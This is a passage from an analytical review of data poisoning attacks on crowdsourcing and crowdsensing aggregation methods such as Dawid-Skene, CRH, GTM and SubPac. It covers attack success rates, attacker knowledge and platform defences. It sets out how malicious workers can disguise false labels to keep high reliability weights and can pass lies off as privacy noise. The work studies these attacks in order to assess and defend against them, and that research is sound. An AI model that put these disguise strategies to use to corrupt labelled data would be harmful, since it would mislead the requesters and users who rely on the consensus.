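Miao and colleagues also plotted every worker's estimated α and β with 5% malicious workers. In the inversion attack, the malicious workers stood out because their values were very low. In the random attack, their values were around 0.5. In the disguised attack, both values were high compared with the honest workers' on all three datasets, so a requester who removed the workers with the worst estimated reliability would have removed honest people first.

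### Why the smile photographs were easy to change

The consensus on the smile photographs changed more than the consensus on the product pairs, even though the photographs had almost three times as many labels per item, which should make a consensus harder to change. Disagreement among honest workers is a plausible reason. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* that malicious workers can easily overturn the consensus on items where honest workers disagree.

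The smile task was hard. According to Li and Yu, the average worker was right 65% of the time on the 159 photographs that two certified experts had also labelled, compared with about 79% for Product and Sentiment. Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan report in *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models* that even certified experts agree on only about 80% of such smiles.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of disagreement from that of the number of labels. It assumes that honest workers err independently and count equally, that malicious workers make up 27% of the crowd, and that a malicious vote counts 1.25 times as much as an honest one, as in the example above. Malicious workers can change an item's answer if their votes on it outweigh the lead that honest votes give the top answer.

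| Case | Honest labels per item | Honest accuracy | Items that could change | Items that changed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 3 | 79% | 39% | at most about 30% |
| Smile | 8 | 65% | 62% | nearly 50% |
| Smile, if workers were as accurate as on Product | 8 | 79% | 38% | – |
| Sentiment | 20 | 79% | 28% | at most about 2% |

At equal accuracy, three labels per item and eight labels per item give almost the same result. Malicious workers are a fixed share of the crowd, so more labels per item also mean more malicious ones. On Product, about a third of the items receive no malicious answer, which limits the damage. On the smile data, only about 4% receive none, but the honest workers' margins are wider. Lowering the accuracy from 79% to 65% raises the share of vulnerable smile items from 38% to 62%, which supports the view that disagreement is the main reason the two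 datasets differ.

The calculation probably understates the effect, because disagreement also lowers the honest workers' weights. A worker who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62, so a malicious worker with an 85% record counts 2.8 times as much and can overturn a two-vote lead on their own. With eight independent honest answers per photograph, 55% of photographs would have a lead of two or less, which helps explain how two malicious workers could change so many.

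Some of the disagreement may be dishonest. *Crowd Labeling* (2013), a survey, attributes most of the labels in a small version of the smile data to "adversary and unreliable labelers". But it infers this from low accuracy, which can have innocent causes. Li and Yu found that some workers were good at one set of photographs and bad at the rest, while others showed the reverse. Two groups who had each learned a different visual cue would produce this pattern. Whatever its cause, the disagreement leaves narrow margins that an attacker can exploit.

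The inversion attack failed even when 27% of the workers were inverting labels, although the tipping point for workers who always lie is 23% if honest workers are right only 65% of the time. The tipping point is higher for the inverting workers because they opposed the consensus rather than the truth. On any item, at least as many honest workers chose the majority label as chose the experts' label, so honest workers agree with a majority-vote consensus at least as often as they are right.

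Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues had already tested crude sabotage on smile photographs in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. Their method, GLAD, estimates each item's difficulty and each worker's ability. They added up to 750 labels from simulated adversaries who tended to give the wrong answer. The accuracy of majority voting fell steeply, while GLAD identified the adversaries and reversed their labels. We can infer little from this about the disguised attack, in which the malicious workers' labels have no such pattern to reverse.

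### How safe are twenty labels?

Sentiment is the exception in the table. By the calculation, 28% of its items could be changed, but the experiment changed at most about 2%. The attack's search procedure may be part of the reason. With twenty honest answers at 79% accuracy, the average lead is about 12 votes, and Dawid-Skene's posterior is within a millionth of 0 or 1. Changing one malicious answer barely moves the posterior, although eight or ten malicious workers lying together might overturn the item. Because the procedure follows small improvements and there are almost none here, the reliability term determines the malicious workers' answers and makes them agree with the consensus.

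Yet on the same tweets, the adapted attack of Tahmasebian and colleagues reduced every method's accuracy to zero. They do not explain why this result differs from that of the earlier experiment. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence that a platform with twenty labels per item could withstand an attack when a quarter of its workers are malicious.

The protection is more convincing against a few malicious workers. Three of them can add at most three votes to an item. At 1.25 times the honest weight, those votes outweigh a lead of two but not a lead of four, and with twenty honest answers the lead is always even. In the calculation, only 1.4% of items have a lead of two or less. On Product, by contrast, about half of the items have a 2–1 split that a single disguised vote could overturn.

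Extra labels protect best when the attacker has a limited number of accounts. If the attacker can add accounts in proportion to the honest crowd, most of that benefit disappears. Extra labels also help less on contested items than on clear ones, because honest workers who disagree almost evenly add votes to both sides.

### Changed labels and wrong labels

Nearly 50% of smile items changed, but this figure may overstate the damage because the change rate counts every change as a success for the attacker. Tahmasebian and colleagues object that some of the original labels were wrong, so the attack may correct them. They measured accuracy against the true labels instead.

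The objection matters most for the smile data. On 160 photographs with expert labels, Whitehill and colleagues found that the majority vote was right on only 71.88%, and GLAD on 78.12%. The attack also tends to change the inferred labels of contested items, which are most likely to have been wrong already.

For example, a consensus might be right on 72% of yes/no items overall, with 86% accuracy on the clear half and 58% on the contested half. If an attacker reverses every label in the contested half, the change rate is 50%, but overall accuracy falls only eight percentage points, to 64%, because accuracy on the contested half falls from 58% to 42%. An attacker who wants particular answers can still succeed despite this small overall effect, and the contested items may be the ones for which the requester needed a crowd.

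### The companion attack on CRH

In a second paper from 2018, Miao and colleagues applied the idea to CRH and to items with more than two possible answers. They built an Android app with 19 multiple-choice trivia questions, each with four options, and 30 smartphone users answered as many as they liked. After collecting these honest answers, the researchers added the malicious ones and then ran CRH.

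The paper distinguishes two attack goals. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to change as many consensus answers as possible, whatever replaces them. In a target attack, the attacker wants particular answers to win on particular questions. Both attacks are bilevel problems like the one for Dawid-Skene, but with CRH as the inner problem. The objective does not reward reliability separately, but a malicious worker still needs weight to change any consensus answer.

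In the availability attack, malicious workers only need to consider two options per question, the current leader and the runner-up. If CRH gives the four options shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the third option is the runner-up and needs the least extra support to overtake the first. In the naive attack, the workers always vote for the runner-up, which is the best strategy against plain voting. In the disguised attack, they vote for the leader on questions where the runner-up has little chance of winning.

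With ten random questions per malicious worker, the disguised attack needed less than 12% of the crowd to be malicious to change 20% of the answers, while the naive attack needed about 21%. In a crowd with 30 honest workers, that is roughly four malicious workers instead of eight. When 10% of the crowd was malicious, the disguised attack needed ten questions per malicious worker to change 20% of the answers, and the naive attack needed 18.

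These percentages come from a test with only 19 questions. Twenty percent is about four questions, and each question moves the change rate by about five points. Averaging over 20 runs evens out the random assignment of questions to malicious workers, but every run used the same honest answers. The experiment shows that disguise helps against CRH, but does not reliably estimate how much it would help on a large platform.

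The naive attack did better here than the inversion attack did against Dawid-Skene on the smile data. One likely reason is that CRH, unlike Dawid-Skene, cannot give a consistent liar a negative weight. The two experiments also used different questions and crowds, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

The worker weights followed the same pattern as the reliability plots for Dawid-Skene. When there were six malicious workers, each answering either five or 15 questions, the disguised workers had high weights compared with the honest workers, and the naive workers had very low weights.

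The damage can also grow without changing the answers. Once malicious workers exceeded 15% of the crowd, the number of changed answers rose more slowly, but the margins on other questions continued to shrink. Miao and colleagues give an example in which the four options' shares go from 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The first option still wins, so the change rate stays the same, but its lead falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

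### Forcing a particular answer

The target attack was harder. The researchers chose 10 or 15 questions and set a target answer for each, which was not always the runner-up. The attack succeeded on a question only if the target became the consensus answer. Even when 27% of workers were malicious, the disguised attack succeeded on no more than about 30% of the targets. It usually needed one or two fewer malicious workers than the naive attack, in which malicious workers always vote for the target answer. Targeting more questions required more malicious workers for the same success rate.

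The experimental design had malicious workers answer only the target questions, so to disguise themselves and gain weight, they had to give up on some targets and vote with the honest workers there. On a real platform, they could gain weight on questions that did not matter to them.

The simpler targeted attack of Tahmasebian and colleagues, in which malicious workers lie on every target and answer truthfully everywhere else, worked this way and required no knowledge of other workers' answers. With few malicious workers, it lowered accuracy on the targets more than the optimised attack, which was stronger only when there were more of them. Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that the optimised attack does less damage in this case because it limits lying to avoid detection, even though the risk of detection is already low when the targets are few. The comparison is not exact, because the simple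 attackers had twenty times as many targets as the optimised ones. Still, an attacker who cares about only a few items may need very little calculation, since honest answers on all the others already make the malicious workers hard to detect.

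## Poisoning numeric answers under CRH and GTM

CRH and GTM combine numeric answers into a weighted mean, so any false value moves the consensus a little. On a multiple-choice item, malicious votes change the consensus label only if they overturn the leading answer. Suppose ten honest workers rate the anger in a headline from 0 to 100, and their consensus is 20. An eleventh worker who answers 60 and has the same weight as the others raises the consensus to 23.6.

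A larger false value would move the consensus further, but it would also be easier to spot. If the honest answers run from 0 to 60, a program that discards outliers would remove a rating of 100. Fang and colleagues therefore keep each false value between the lowest and highest honest answers to the same item. This also limits the damage, because a weighted mean of values within that range must also fall within it. If all honest workers report temperatures between 19 and 21 degrees, the consensus stays between 19 and 21. But if one careless worker reports 45, the attacker can also report values up to 45.

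### What the attacker maximises

Miao and colleagues had limited their attack on CRH to multiple-choice answers and left other types of data to future work. In the numeric version, the attacker chooses some target items and looks for the false values that maximise the average of

(consensus after the attack − consensus before the attack)²

over those targets. This is again a bilevel problem, with CRH or GTM as the inner problem. The attacker knows the method and all the honest answers, although Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who see only some of them.

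As in the attack on Dawid-Skene, the search alternates between recomputing the weights and, with the weights held fixed, adjusting the false values to increase the objective. The slope for one false value is proportional to

2 × (shift of the consensus so far) × (the worker's weight / total weight on the item)

The last factor is the worker's share of the weight, which is how far the consensus moves when the false value moves by one point. A worker with one eleventh of the weight has to raise an answer by 11 points to raise the consensus by one. Under GTM, the prior on the truth also has a share of the weight, which slightly reduces every worker's influence. If a step would take a value outside the honest range, the program sets it to the nearest end of the range.

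### Why some targets are not worth a lie

A lie lowers the worker's weight on every item they answer, but how far it moves the estimate depends on the item. If all weights are equal, a value 40 points from the consensus moves the estimate by 3.6 points for an item with ten honest answers and by 0.4 for an item with a hundred. Both lies lower the worker's weight by about the same amount. Fang and colleagues' malicious workers therefore give up some targets, as in the disguised attacks on multiple-choice items.

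How well this attack works depends on how quickly honest answers restore the attacker's weight. Suppose 38 honest workers give answers with an average squared distance of 400 from the consensus, and ten of them answer each item. One malicious worker lies by 40 points on some targets and matches the consensus on the rest. The table uses average distances per answer, measured from the consensus before the attack, and leaves out GTM's priors.

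| Targets with a false answer | Weight relative to an honest worker, CRH | Weight relative to an honest worker, GTM | Average squared shift over all targets, CRH | Average squared shift over all targets, GTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

Under GTM, a worker who lies on a tenth of the targets has ten times the weight of one who lies on all of them, and does more than six times the damage. CRH uses a logarithm to compute weights, so lying on fewer targets raises a worker's weight only a little, and dropping targets as promising as the ones kept reduces the damage. The attacker gains mainly by dropping targets whose answers would hardly have moved.

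The squared objective adds to the advantage of concentrating on a few targets, because one shift of 8 points counts as much as 64 shifts of one point. However, the search may miss the best choice of targets because the weights stay fixed during each adjustment. Fang and colleagues do not report how many targets their workers gave up.

### The experiments

Fang and colleagues used one artificial dataset, Synthetic, and two real ones, Emotion and Weather. For Synthetic, they drew true values between 20 and 30 and gave each worker a standard deviation between 0 and 30, which made many workers' errors larger than the differences between items. Emotion contains ratings of short texts. Weather contains temperature forecasts for 88 US cities from three forecasting services.

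The researchers picked the targets at random from items with at least ten honest answers, and malicious workers answered only the targets. The last column follows from these rules when 10% of the workers are malicious.

| Dataset | Honest workers | Items | Honest answers per item | Targets | Answers per honest worker | Answers per malicious worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 500 | 4,000 | 12.5 | 400 | 100 | about 7 |
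| Emotion | 38 | 700 | 10 | 60 | 184 | 15 |
| Weather | 152 | 7,568 | 124 | 100 | 6,164 | about 80 |

The optimised attack produced larger shifts than two simpler attacks. In the random attack, each malicious worker picks a number at random from the honest range. In the maximum attack, each gives the highest honest answer. The results, averaged over 50 trials, varied little. Starting the requester's program and the attacker's model from different random weights did not weaken the optimised attack.

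Random values can fall on either side of the consensus and partly cancel out. The maximum attack always pushes upward, even if there is more room below. For example, if the honest answers run from 0 to 80 and the consensus is 70, an attacker has 10 points of room above and 70 below. The optimised attack can push either way, which may explain part of its advantage, separately from any benefit of disguise.

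The damage from the optimised attack grew considerably with the share of malicious workers, while that from the random attack grew only slightly. Some of this growth comes from squaring the shift in the estimate. On Emotion, 10% malicious workers means one false value beside ten honest ones, and 30% means four. With equal weights and false values that are 40 points off, the shift rises from 3.6 to 11.4 points, but the squared shift rises tenfold, from 13 to 131.

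### High weights and short records

Fang and colleagues compared workers' weights under CRH and their variances under GTM when 20% of workers were malicious. In the optimised attack, malicious workers had higher weights and smaller variances than honest workers, so a requester could not have found them by looking for low reliability. The researchers rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1, which preserves the order of the workers but hides the size of the differences.

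They attribute these results to the disguise, but under CRH the number of answers each worker gives probably matters too, because their version uses total distances and so favours workers with few answers. Suppose that each of the 38 honest workers on Emotion gives 184 answers and misses the consensus by 20 points each time, while four malicious workers give 15 answers each and miss by 40. The squared distances total 73,600 for an honest worker and 24,000 for a malicious one, so their weights are 3.67 and 4.79. Each malicious worker gets 30% more weight than an honest one despite being twice as far off on every answer. With average distances, a malicious worker's weight would be 2.60 and an honest worker's 3.99.

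The attackers' short records suggest that the damage to CRH would have been smaller with average distances. They do not explain why the optimised attack beat the two simpler ones, because the workers in those attacks had equally short records. Nor do they explain the small variances under GTM, which takes the number of answers into account.

### What a shift of 93.69 means

Fang and colleagues report an "estimation error" of 93.69 on Emotion under CRH when 10% of workers are malicious. This is an average squared shift, and its square root is about 9.7 points on a scale they describe as running from −100 to 100.

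Only a seventh of the items use that scale. The ratings come from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), in which workers rated 100 headlines in seven ways. They scored six emotions, such as anger and surprise, from 0 to 100, and the overall positive or negative mood from −100 to 100. For most items, 9.7 points is therefore nearly a tenth of the scale rather than a twentieth.

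If ten honest answers and one false one had equal weight, the false value would have to be 106 points from the consensus to cause a shift of 9.7 points, which is impossible on a scale of 0 to 100. The malicious workers therefore probably had well above the average weight on many targets, either because they disguised themselves or because their records were short.

The average squared change does not show how the damage was distributed across the 60 targets. Moving 14 targets by 20 points and leaving the other 46 unchanged would give an average of 93.3, nearly the same as moving all 60 by 9.7 points. An attacker who wants a particular result would need to know how often individual targets moved by a useful amount.

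Like the change rate, the figure compares the consensus with its value before the attack, not with the truth. If *e* is the consensus's original error and *s* is the shift, the new squared error is

(*e* + *s*)² = *e*² + *s*² + 2*es*

When the direction of the shift is unrelated to the original error, the last term averages to zero, and the attack adds 93.69 to the mean squared error. If the attack tends to push the consensus back towards the truth, it adds less. The original consensus was better for some kinds of rating than others. Snow and colleagues found that the average of ten workers' ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.84 for mood, but only 0.50 for surprise.

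Experiments on random targets show the effect on a typical item, which may not be the kind an attacker would choose. An attacker who only wants to cause damage could do better than these results suggest by picking items with few answers and a wide range of honest answers. One who needs to change a particular temperature has to work with the range of honest readings for that item, which may be narrow.

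### Privacy noise as cover

The range of honest answers can also be wide because of a privacy measure. Answers such as location or health readings can reveal personal information, so some systems have workers add random noise to their answers before submitting them. Differential privacy, in its basic form, guarantees that no submission is more than *e*^ε times as likely under one real answer as under another. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, the likelihoods can differ by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 0.1 by only 1.1. The usual methods make the noise proportional to 1/ε, so reducing the budget from 1 to 0.1 makes the noise ten times as large.

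*Disguised as Privacy* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious workers can pass off false values as this noise. For example, suppose an honest worker is typically 20 points from the consensus before adding noise with a standard deviation of 50. The worker's average squared distance is 20² + 50² = 2,900. A malicious worker who adds no noise and shifts every answer by 50 points has a squared distance of only 2,500, so they get slightly more weight. When CRH averages the answers, the honest workers' noise partly cancels out because it is equally likely to go up or down, but the malicious shift does not because it always goes the same way.

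A constant shift without any scatter could still look suspicious. *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the attack, which draws the false values from a distribution close to that of the noisy honest answers, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means μ apart, this divergence is μ²/(2σ²). If the attacker keeps it to at most η, the largest possible shift is σ√(2η), so doubling the noise doubles the shift an attacker can hide.

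In their tests without additional defences, this version did about as much damage as the 2023 attack. With bell-curve noise, it did more than Fang and colleagues' attack, which was designed for systems without noise. Stronger privacy increased the damage, but by less than the formula implies. The guarantee they used with bell-curve noise has a second parameter, δ, which allows a small exception to the limit on likelihoods. Reducing δ from 0.25 to 0.0001 at ε = 0.1 makes the noise 2.4 times as large, which should raise the squared shift nearly sixfold, but the measured damage rose by 37% on Emotion and 19% on artificial data.

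These figures compare the expected consensus before and after the attack, so they leave out the error from the privacy noise itself. With ten equally weighted workers and a noise standard deviation of 50, that noise typically moves the consensus by about 16 points even if nobody attacks.

For multiple-choice answers, workers can protect their privacy by sometimes reporting a different label. On a yes/no item, a standard method has them give their real answer with probability *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε), which is 95% at ε = 3 and 73% at ε = 1. The added disagreement narrows the margins an attacker has to overcome. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to LDP-Based Privacy-Preserving Crowdsensing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on the smile photographs with privacy protection of this general kind. The attack's average damage rose by 86.4% when ε was lowered from 3 to 1.

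*Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* finds that a smaller privacy budget, which means stronger privacy, can make estimates of a whole population's mean and variance more secure against attack. Stronger privacy can have the opposite effect on CRH, which, unlike those estimates, depends on judging each worker's reliability. CRH judges reliability by distance from the consensus, and noise makes honest and malicious workers harder to tell apart by that measure.

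## How much the attacker needs to know

In the disguised attacks on Dawid-Skene, CRH and GTM, the attacker reads every honest answer before choosing the false ones and knows which aggregation method the requester will run. Few real attackers have this information. Tahmasebian and colleagues ran such attacks and concluded that the attacks "may not be a realistic threat to crowdsourcing applications".

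### The case for assuming full knowledge

Miao and colleagues make this assumption because they want to know how much damage is possible in the worst case, and because they think an attacker could get the honest answers by intercepting traffic between the workers and the server. Fang and colleagues add that some crowd data is public.

Assuming an attacker who sees everything is useful for proving that a system is safe, since a method that withstands this attacker also withstands one who sees less. The assumption is less useful for proving that a system is in danger, because a method that fails under it may still be adequate against real attackers.

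On a paid labelling platform, an attacker is unlikely to get honest workers' answers by interception or from public data. Workers normally see only their own items, and encrypted connections hide their submissions from eavesdroppers. Bribing honest workers or stealing their passwords would take a lot of money or effort. To see 30% of the answers in Fang and colleagues' Emotion data, an attacker would need access to the accounts of about 11 of the 38 honest workers, which is more than the nine malicious workers in the partial-knowledge experiment on that data. An attacker who controlled 11 more accounts could also submit false answers through them, which would probably do more damage than reading the honest ones.

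Open sensing systems are more exposed, because weather readings and drivers' traffic reports are often public.

Even public answers help an attacker less if they arrive after the attacker has to answer. In Miao and colleagues' attack on CRH, the malicious answers come in after all the honest ones and before the aggregation starts. Suppose instead that the attacker must answer when only five of nine honest workers have answered a yes/no item, three to two for "yes", and that each honest worker is right 65% of the time. A malicious "no" worth 1.25 honest votes overturns the result only if the final honest split is five to four for "yes", which has a 31% chance. An attacker who could wait for all nine answers would know in advance whether the lie would work.

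### Attackers who see no answers

An attacker who cannot see anyone's answers can still look at the items. The simple attacks that Tahmasebian and colleagues tested rely on this. When there were few malicious workers, the targeted simple attack beat the optimised attack.

However, those simulated workers knew more than a real attacker would. They always gave the right answer when they meant to be honest and the wrong one when they meant to lie, which requires knowing the correct answers. On the product pairs, they lied on 20% of items, so their record would be 80% correct even if every lie failed. That accuracy gives a log-odds weight of 1.39.

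A real attacker has to judge each pair before choosing an answer. If they are right 80% of the time, like a typical honest worker, they answer 80% of the non-target pairs correctly. They also answer 20% of the targets correctly by accident, because reversing a wrong judgment gives the right answer. Their overall accuracy is 68%, which gives them a weight of 0.75. The experiment may therefore have given the malicious workers nearly twice the influence they could have earned using their own judgment.

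### Seeing some of the items

Miao and colleagues also tested their attack on Dawid-Skene when the attacker has less information. The attacker sees all the honest labels for some items and none for the rest. The malicious workers label only the visible items, and the attacker solves the same optimisation problem as before, treating those items as the whole dataset.

With 3% malicious workers, this attack changed more answers than random or inverted labels did at every level of visibility from 30% to 100%, and its advantage grew as the attacker saw more. On the smile photographs, the malicious workers' estimated reliability stayed high even when the attacker saw only 30% of the items.

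The researchers gave the attacker a large advantage by drawing the malicious workers' items at random from the visible ones, so the attacker had the honest labels for every photograph these workers received. On a platform that assigns items at random from the full set, only about 83 of a worker's 277 photographs would be visible at the 30% level, and the worker would have to judge the other 194 unaided. Answering those honestly would still build up trust, but the worker could tell 70% fewer well-informed lies.

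### Seeing some of the answers to each item

Fang and colleagues instead let the attacker see the numbers from only some of the honest workers for each target. The attacker still knows the aggregation method and needs no answers for items outside the targets.

To choose useful lies, the attacker first has to estimate the consensus on each target from the answers they can see. The attack uses bootstrapping, a standard statistical technique that repeatedly samples from the available data. If the attacker can see five workers' answers, the attack draws five of those workers at random, allowing repeats, and computes the weighted mean of their answers. It repeats this 500 times and averages the results.

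When 20% of workers were malicious, the damage grew with the share of answers the attacker could see. The attack beat the random and maximum attacks in most cases. Bootstrapping made the attack only slightly better than using a single weighted mean of the visible answers.

The small gain is unsurprising, because resampling adds no information about the workers the attacker cannot see. If the visible answers are 10, 20 and 60 with equal weights, their mean is 30, and the average over many resamples is also 30. Fang and colleagues prove that the resampled errors approach the right distribution as the number of visible workers grows without bound. But on Emotion, each item has ten honest answers, so an attacker with 30% visibility sees only three.

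Missing answers also limit the size of the lies, because the false values have to stay within the range of the honest answers the attacker can see. If the answers follow a bell curve, the range of three answers is on average 55% as wide as the range of ten. Damage is measured as a squared shift, so halving every lie would cut the damage to about a quarter if the weights stayed the same.

### SubPac: attacking an unknown method

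Chen and colleagues dropped the other assumption, that the attacker knows the aggregation method. Their attack, SubPac, is "black-box" only in this sense. In the main experiments, the attacker still sees all the honest labels, whereas a black-box attacker as Tahmasebian and colleagues define it sees none.

Since the requester's method is hidden, the attacker picks a known method as a substitute, runs it on the honest labels and works out which false labels would most damage its results. The malicious workers then submit those labels, hoping they also work against the requester's method.

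SubPac can use several substitutes because many aggregation methods finish with the same kind of calculation. Each label has a running total, each worker's answer adds something to the totals, and the highest total wins. For yes/no items, the methods differ only in what they add:

| Method | Added to the label the worker chose | Added to the other label | Starting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
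| Weighted voting | the worker's weight | 0 | 0 |
| ZenCrowd | ln *w*, where *w* is the worker's accuracy | ln(1 − *w*) | 0 |
| Dawid-Skene | ln of the chance of this answer if the chosen label is true | ln of the chance of this answer if the other label is true | ln of the label's overall share |

For example, under ZenCrowd a "yes" from a worker who is right 80% of the time adds −0.22 to the log-likelihood of "yes" and −1.61 to that of "no". The difference is 1.39, the same log-odds weight as in the one-coin version of Dawid-Skene.

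Once the program has the workers' weights, it can use one formula to calculate how a malicious label moves the totals under any of the four methods. Only the step that estimates the weights has to change. The attacker's objective also works for all of them:

maximise (average change in the consensus) − λ × (average disagreement between the malicious labels and the consensus before the attack)

The second term replaces the estimated reliability in Miao and colleagues' objective, which majority voting does not have.

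### Choosing which items to label

SubPac also chooses which items the malicious workers label. Chen and colleagues argue that workers on real platforms can often pick what they label, while earlier attacks assumed random assignment. For each malicious worker and item, SubPac sets a probability that the worker labels the item, then adjusts these probabilities together with the labels. A penalty keeps the total number of labels within the attacker's budget. At the end, SubPac rounds the probabilities and labels to definite choices.

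Attackers gain most from choosing which items to label when vulnerable items are rare. Each tweet has twenty honest labels, and by the rough calculation only about 14 of the 1,000 tweets have a lead of two votes or less. A worker who receives 235 tweets at random would get about three of these, while one who can choose could label all 14. About half of the product pairs have a 2–1 split, so choosing freely can at most double the share of labels that fall on such pairs.

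The attacker needs the honest workers' labels to find the items that closely split them. Without those labels, the best guide is probably how hard each item is to judge, since a photograph that a malicious worker finds hard is likely to have divided the honest workers too.

### Why attacks transfer, and how well

Chen and colleagues built attacks on each of the four substitutes and tried them on eight methods, including CATD, GLAD and the substitutes themselves. They reused the product pairs and tweets and added two datasets, one in which workers judged the order of events in a text and one in which they judged whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment). The success rate is the share of previously correct labels that the attack made wrong. Unlike the change rate, it does not count wrong labels that the attack corrected.

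Attacks built on the two probabilistic substitutes, ZenCrowd and Dawid-Skene, had average success rates between 11% and 55%. The researchers added five malicious workers to each dataset, a small share of the crowd, but each labelled half the items. The columns on labels are calculated from these numbers.

| Dataset | Malicious share of workers | Labels per honest worker | Labels per malicious worker | Malicious share of labels | Average success |
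|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event order | 6% | 61 | 231 | 20% | 26% |
| Entailment | 3% | 49 | 400 | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment | 6% | 235 | 500 | 11% | 11% |
| Product | 3% | 142 | about 4,160 | 45% | 55% |

On Product, the five malicious workers supplied almost as many labels as the 176 honest workers combined, so the high success rate there is weak evidence of what 3% of a crowd could do if everyone had a similar workload.

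The averages also include cases where the substitute and the target were the same method. Success varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each substitute's average success over all eight targets, with its lowest result in brackets.

| Substitute | Event order | Entailment | Sentiment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 45% (0%) | 39% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 57% (2%) |
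| Weighted voting | 21% (0%) | 34% (0%) | 13% (0.1%) | 55% (1%) |
| ZenCrowd | 20% (16%) | 55% (28%) | 10% (7%) | 40% (1%) |
| Dawid-Skene | 32% (22%) | 27% (19%) | 12% (9%) | 71% (46%) |

Attacks built on the voting methods did about as well on average as the others, but they were risky because their success depended on which method they targeted. They succeeded against Dawid-Skene on less than 1% of items in three datasets and on at most 6% in the fourth. Attacks built on Dawid-Skene worked to some extent against every target.

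This is probably because the vote is close on the same items under all these methods, and a false label pushes the result in the same direction as long as the worker's weight is positive. The methods differ mainly in how severely they penalise a bad record. Labels that preserve a worker's weight under Dawid-Skene are also safe to use against majority voting, which ignores records, but labels designed for majority voting may ruin the worker's record under Dawid-Skene.

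Some of the highest figures probably have another cause. An attack built on majority voting flipped 99.9% of the product labels that ZenCrowd had gotten right. ZenCrowd seems to have passed its tipping point and swapped "yes" and "no", which malicious workers with 45% of the labels could plausibly cause.

SubPac's success rate also differs between experiments without explanation. In an earlier test against Dawid-Skene, it stayed below 10% on event order and Sentiment when five malicious workers each labelled 40% of the items. In the transfer test, with Dawid-Skene as both substitute and target, it reached 27% and 14% when five workers each labelled 50%. The extra labels seem too few to account for this increase, so the exact transfer figures deserve some caution.

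### How reliable the malicious workers looked

Chen and colleagues tested whether known-answer questions would expose SubPac's workers. They added two malicious workers, who labelled as many items as the average honest worker, and tested them on ten randomly selected items. On Sentiment, the malicious workers were right 86.9% of the time and the honest ones 79.5%. On Product, the figures were 90.5% and 78.6%. The malicious workers did worse than the honest ones on the other two datasets, with 75.4% against 84.0% on event order and 74.1% against 83.5% on entailment.

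Across the four datasets, average ability was 81.7% for the malicious workers and 81.4% for the honest ones. The paper describes the malicious workers as more able on average, but the difference is so small that it would be fairer to say they looked ordinary.

The malicious workers in Miao and colleagues' attack scored far below honest workers in this test, although Dawid-Skene had rated them highly in the original experiments. Both results can be true because false labels that change the consensus can mislead Dawid-Skene but don't change the known answers.

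### When SubPac sees less

In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues let the attacker see the honest labels for only 30% of the items. The malicious workers labelled only those items. Each dataset had five malicious workers, except Product, which had one. The attacker used Dawid-Skene as the substitute for the real method, which was weighted voting.

Success fell to 1.84% on event order, 1.39% on entailment, 0.16% on Sentiment and 0.30% on Product. The malicious workers gave nearly 700 labels on event order to make about eight answers wrong, and on Sentiment they changed the answers for one or two tweets. SubPac's average success was still almost seven times that of Miao and colleagues' attack under the same conditions, but both attacks did almost no harm to overall accuracy.

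Only part of this drop comes from the missing information. With every label visible, the same substitute had succeeded against weighted voting on 12 to 48% of items. But in that experiment each malicious worker labelled half the items instead of 30%, and Product had five malicious workers instead of one. The restricted attacker also couldn't choose which items to label, because each worker had to label 30% of the dataset and could see exactly 30%. Labelling fewer items, and only the closest of the visible ones, might have done better per label.

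### Learning from the results

An attacker who returns to the same platform can make up for some of the missing information by watching what happens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Data Poisoning Attack in Crowdsensing Systems* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) approaches the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error.

How much an attacker can learn depends on the requester's feedback. If a requester pays only for answers that match the consensus, a worker can infer the consensus on each yes/no item from whether they were paid. Over many items, an attacker can learn which lies succeed without seeing an honest worker's answer. A requester who reports only a total, such as 85 accepted answers out of 100, reveals much less. A traffic app can't withhold its results this way, because its purpose is to show them to users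 on a map.

### What a platform can withhold

Keeping the aggregation method secret offers little protection by itself. An attacker who had the honest labels and used Dawid-Skene as a substitute for the unknown method did some damage to all eight methods that Chen and colleagues tested. Hiding the honest answers is more useful, at least until the requester has closed the item and computed the consensus. If the requester publishes the data later, removing the worker identities makes it harder for an attacker to calculate each worker's weight.

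Hiding answers does not stop an attacker who is targeting a few items and can judge them without help. Random assignment is a better defence against this attacker. Suppose that ten of 200 workers are malicious and each item goes to ten workers. If workers choose their own items, all ten malicious workers can answer the same target. If the platform assigns items at random, the chance that three or more of them receive it is about 0.9%. This protection disappears if workers can skip items without penalty until the target comes up.

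Random assignment gives much less protection against attackers who want to spoil as many answers as possible and don't care which. Miao and colleagues assigned items at random in all their experiments on Dawid-Skene, including the one in which 27% of the workers were malicious and changed nearly half of the smile labels.

A limit on labels per worker would reduce the damage from a few very active accounts. If the platform had capped everyone on Product at twice the honest average, the five malicious workers in the transfer test could have supplied about 5% of the labels instead of 45%. Such a cap would also turn away the most productive honest workers, and an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

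Sensing systems have fewer of these options. A traffic app cannot send drivers to randomly chosen streets, so an attacker who cares about one street can have every phone they control report from there and watch the map to see whether the attack worked.

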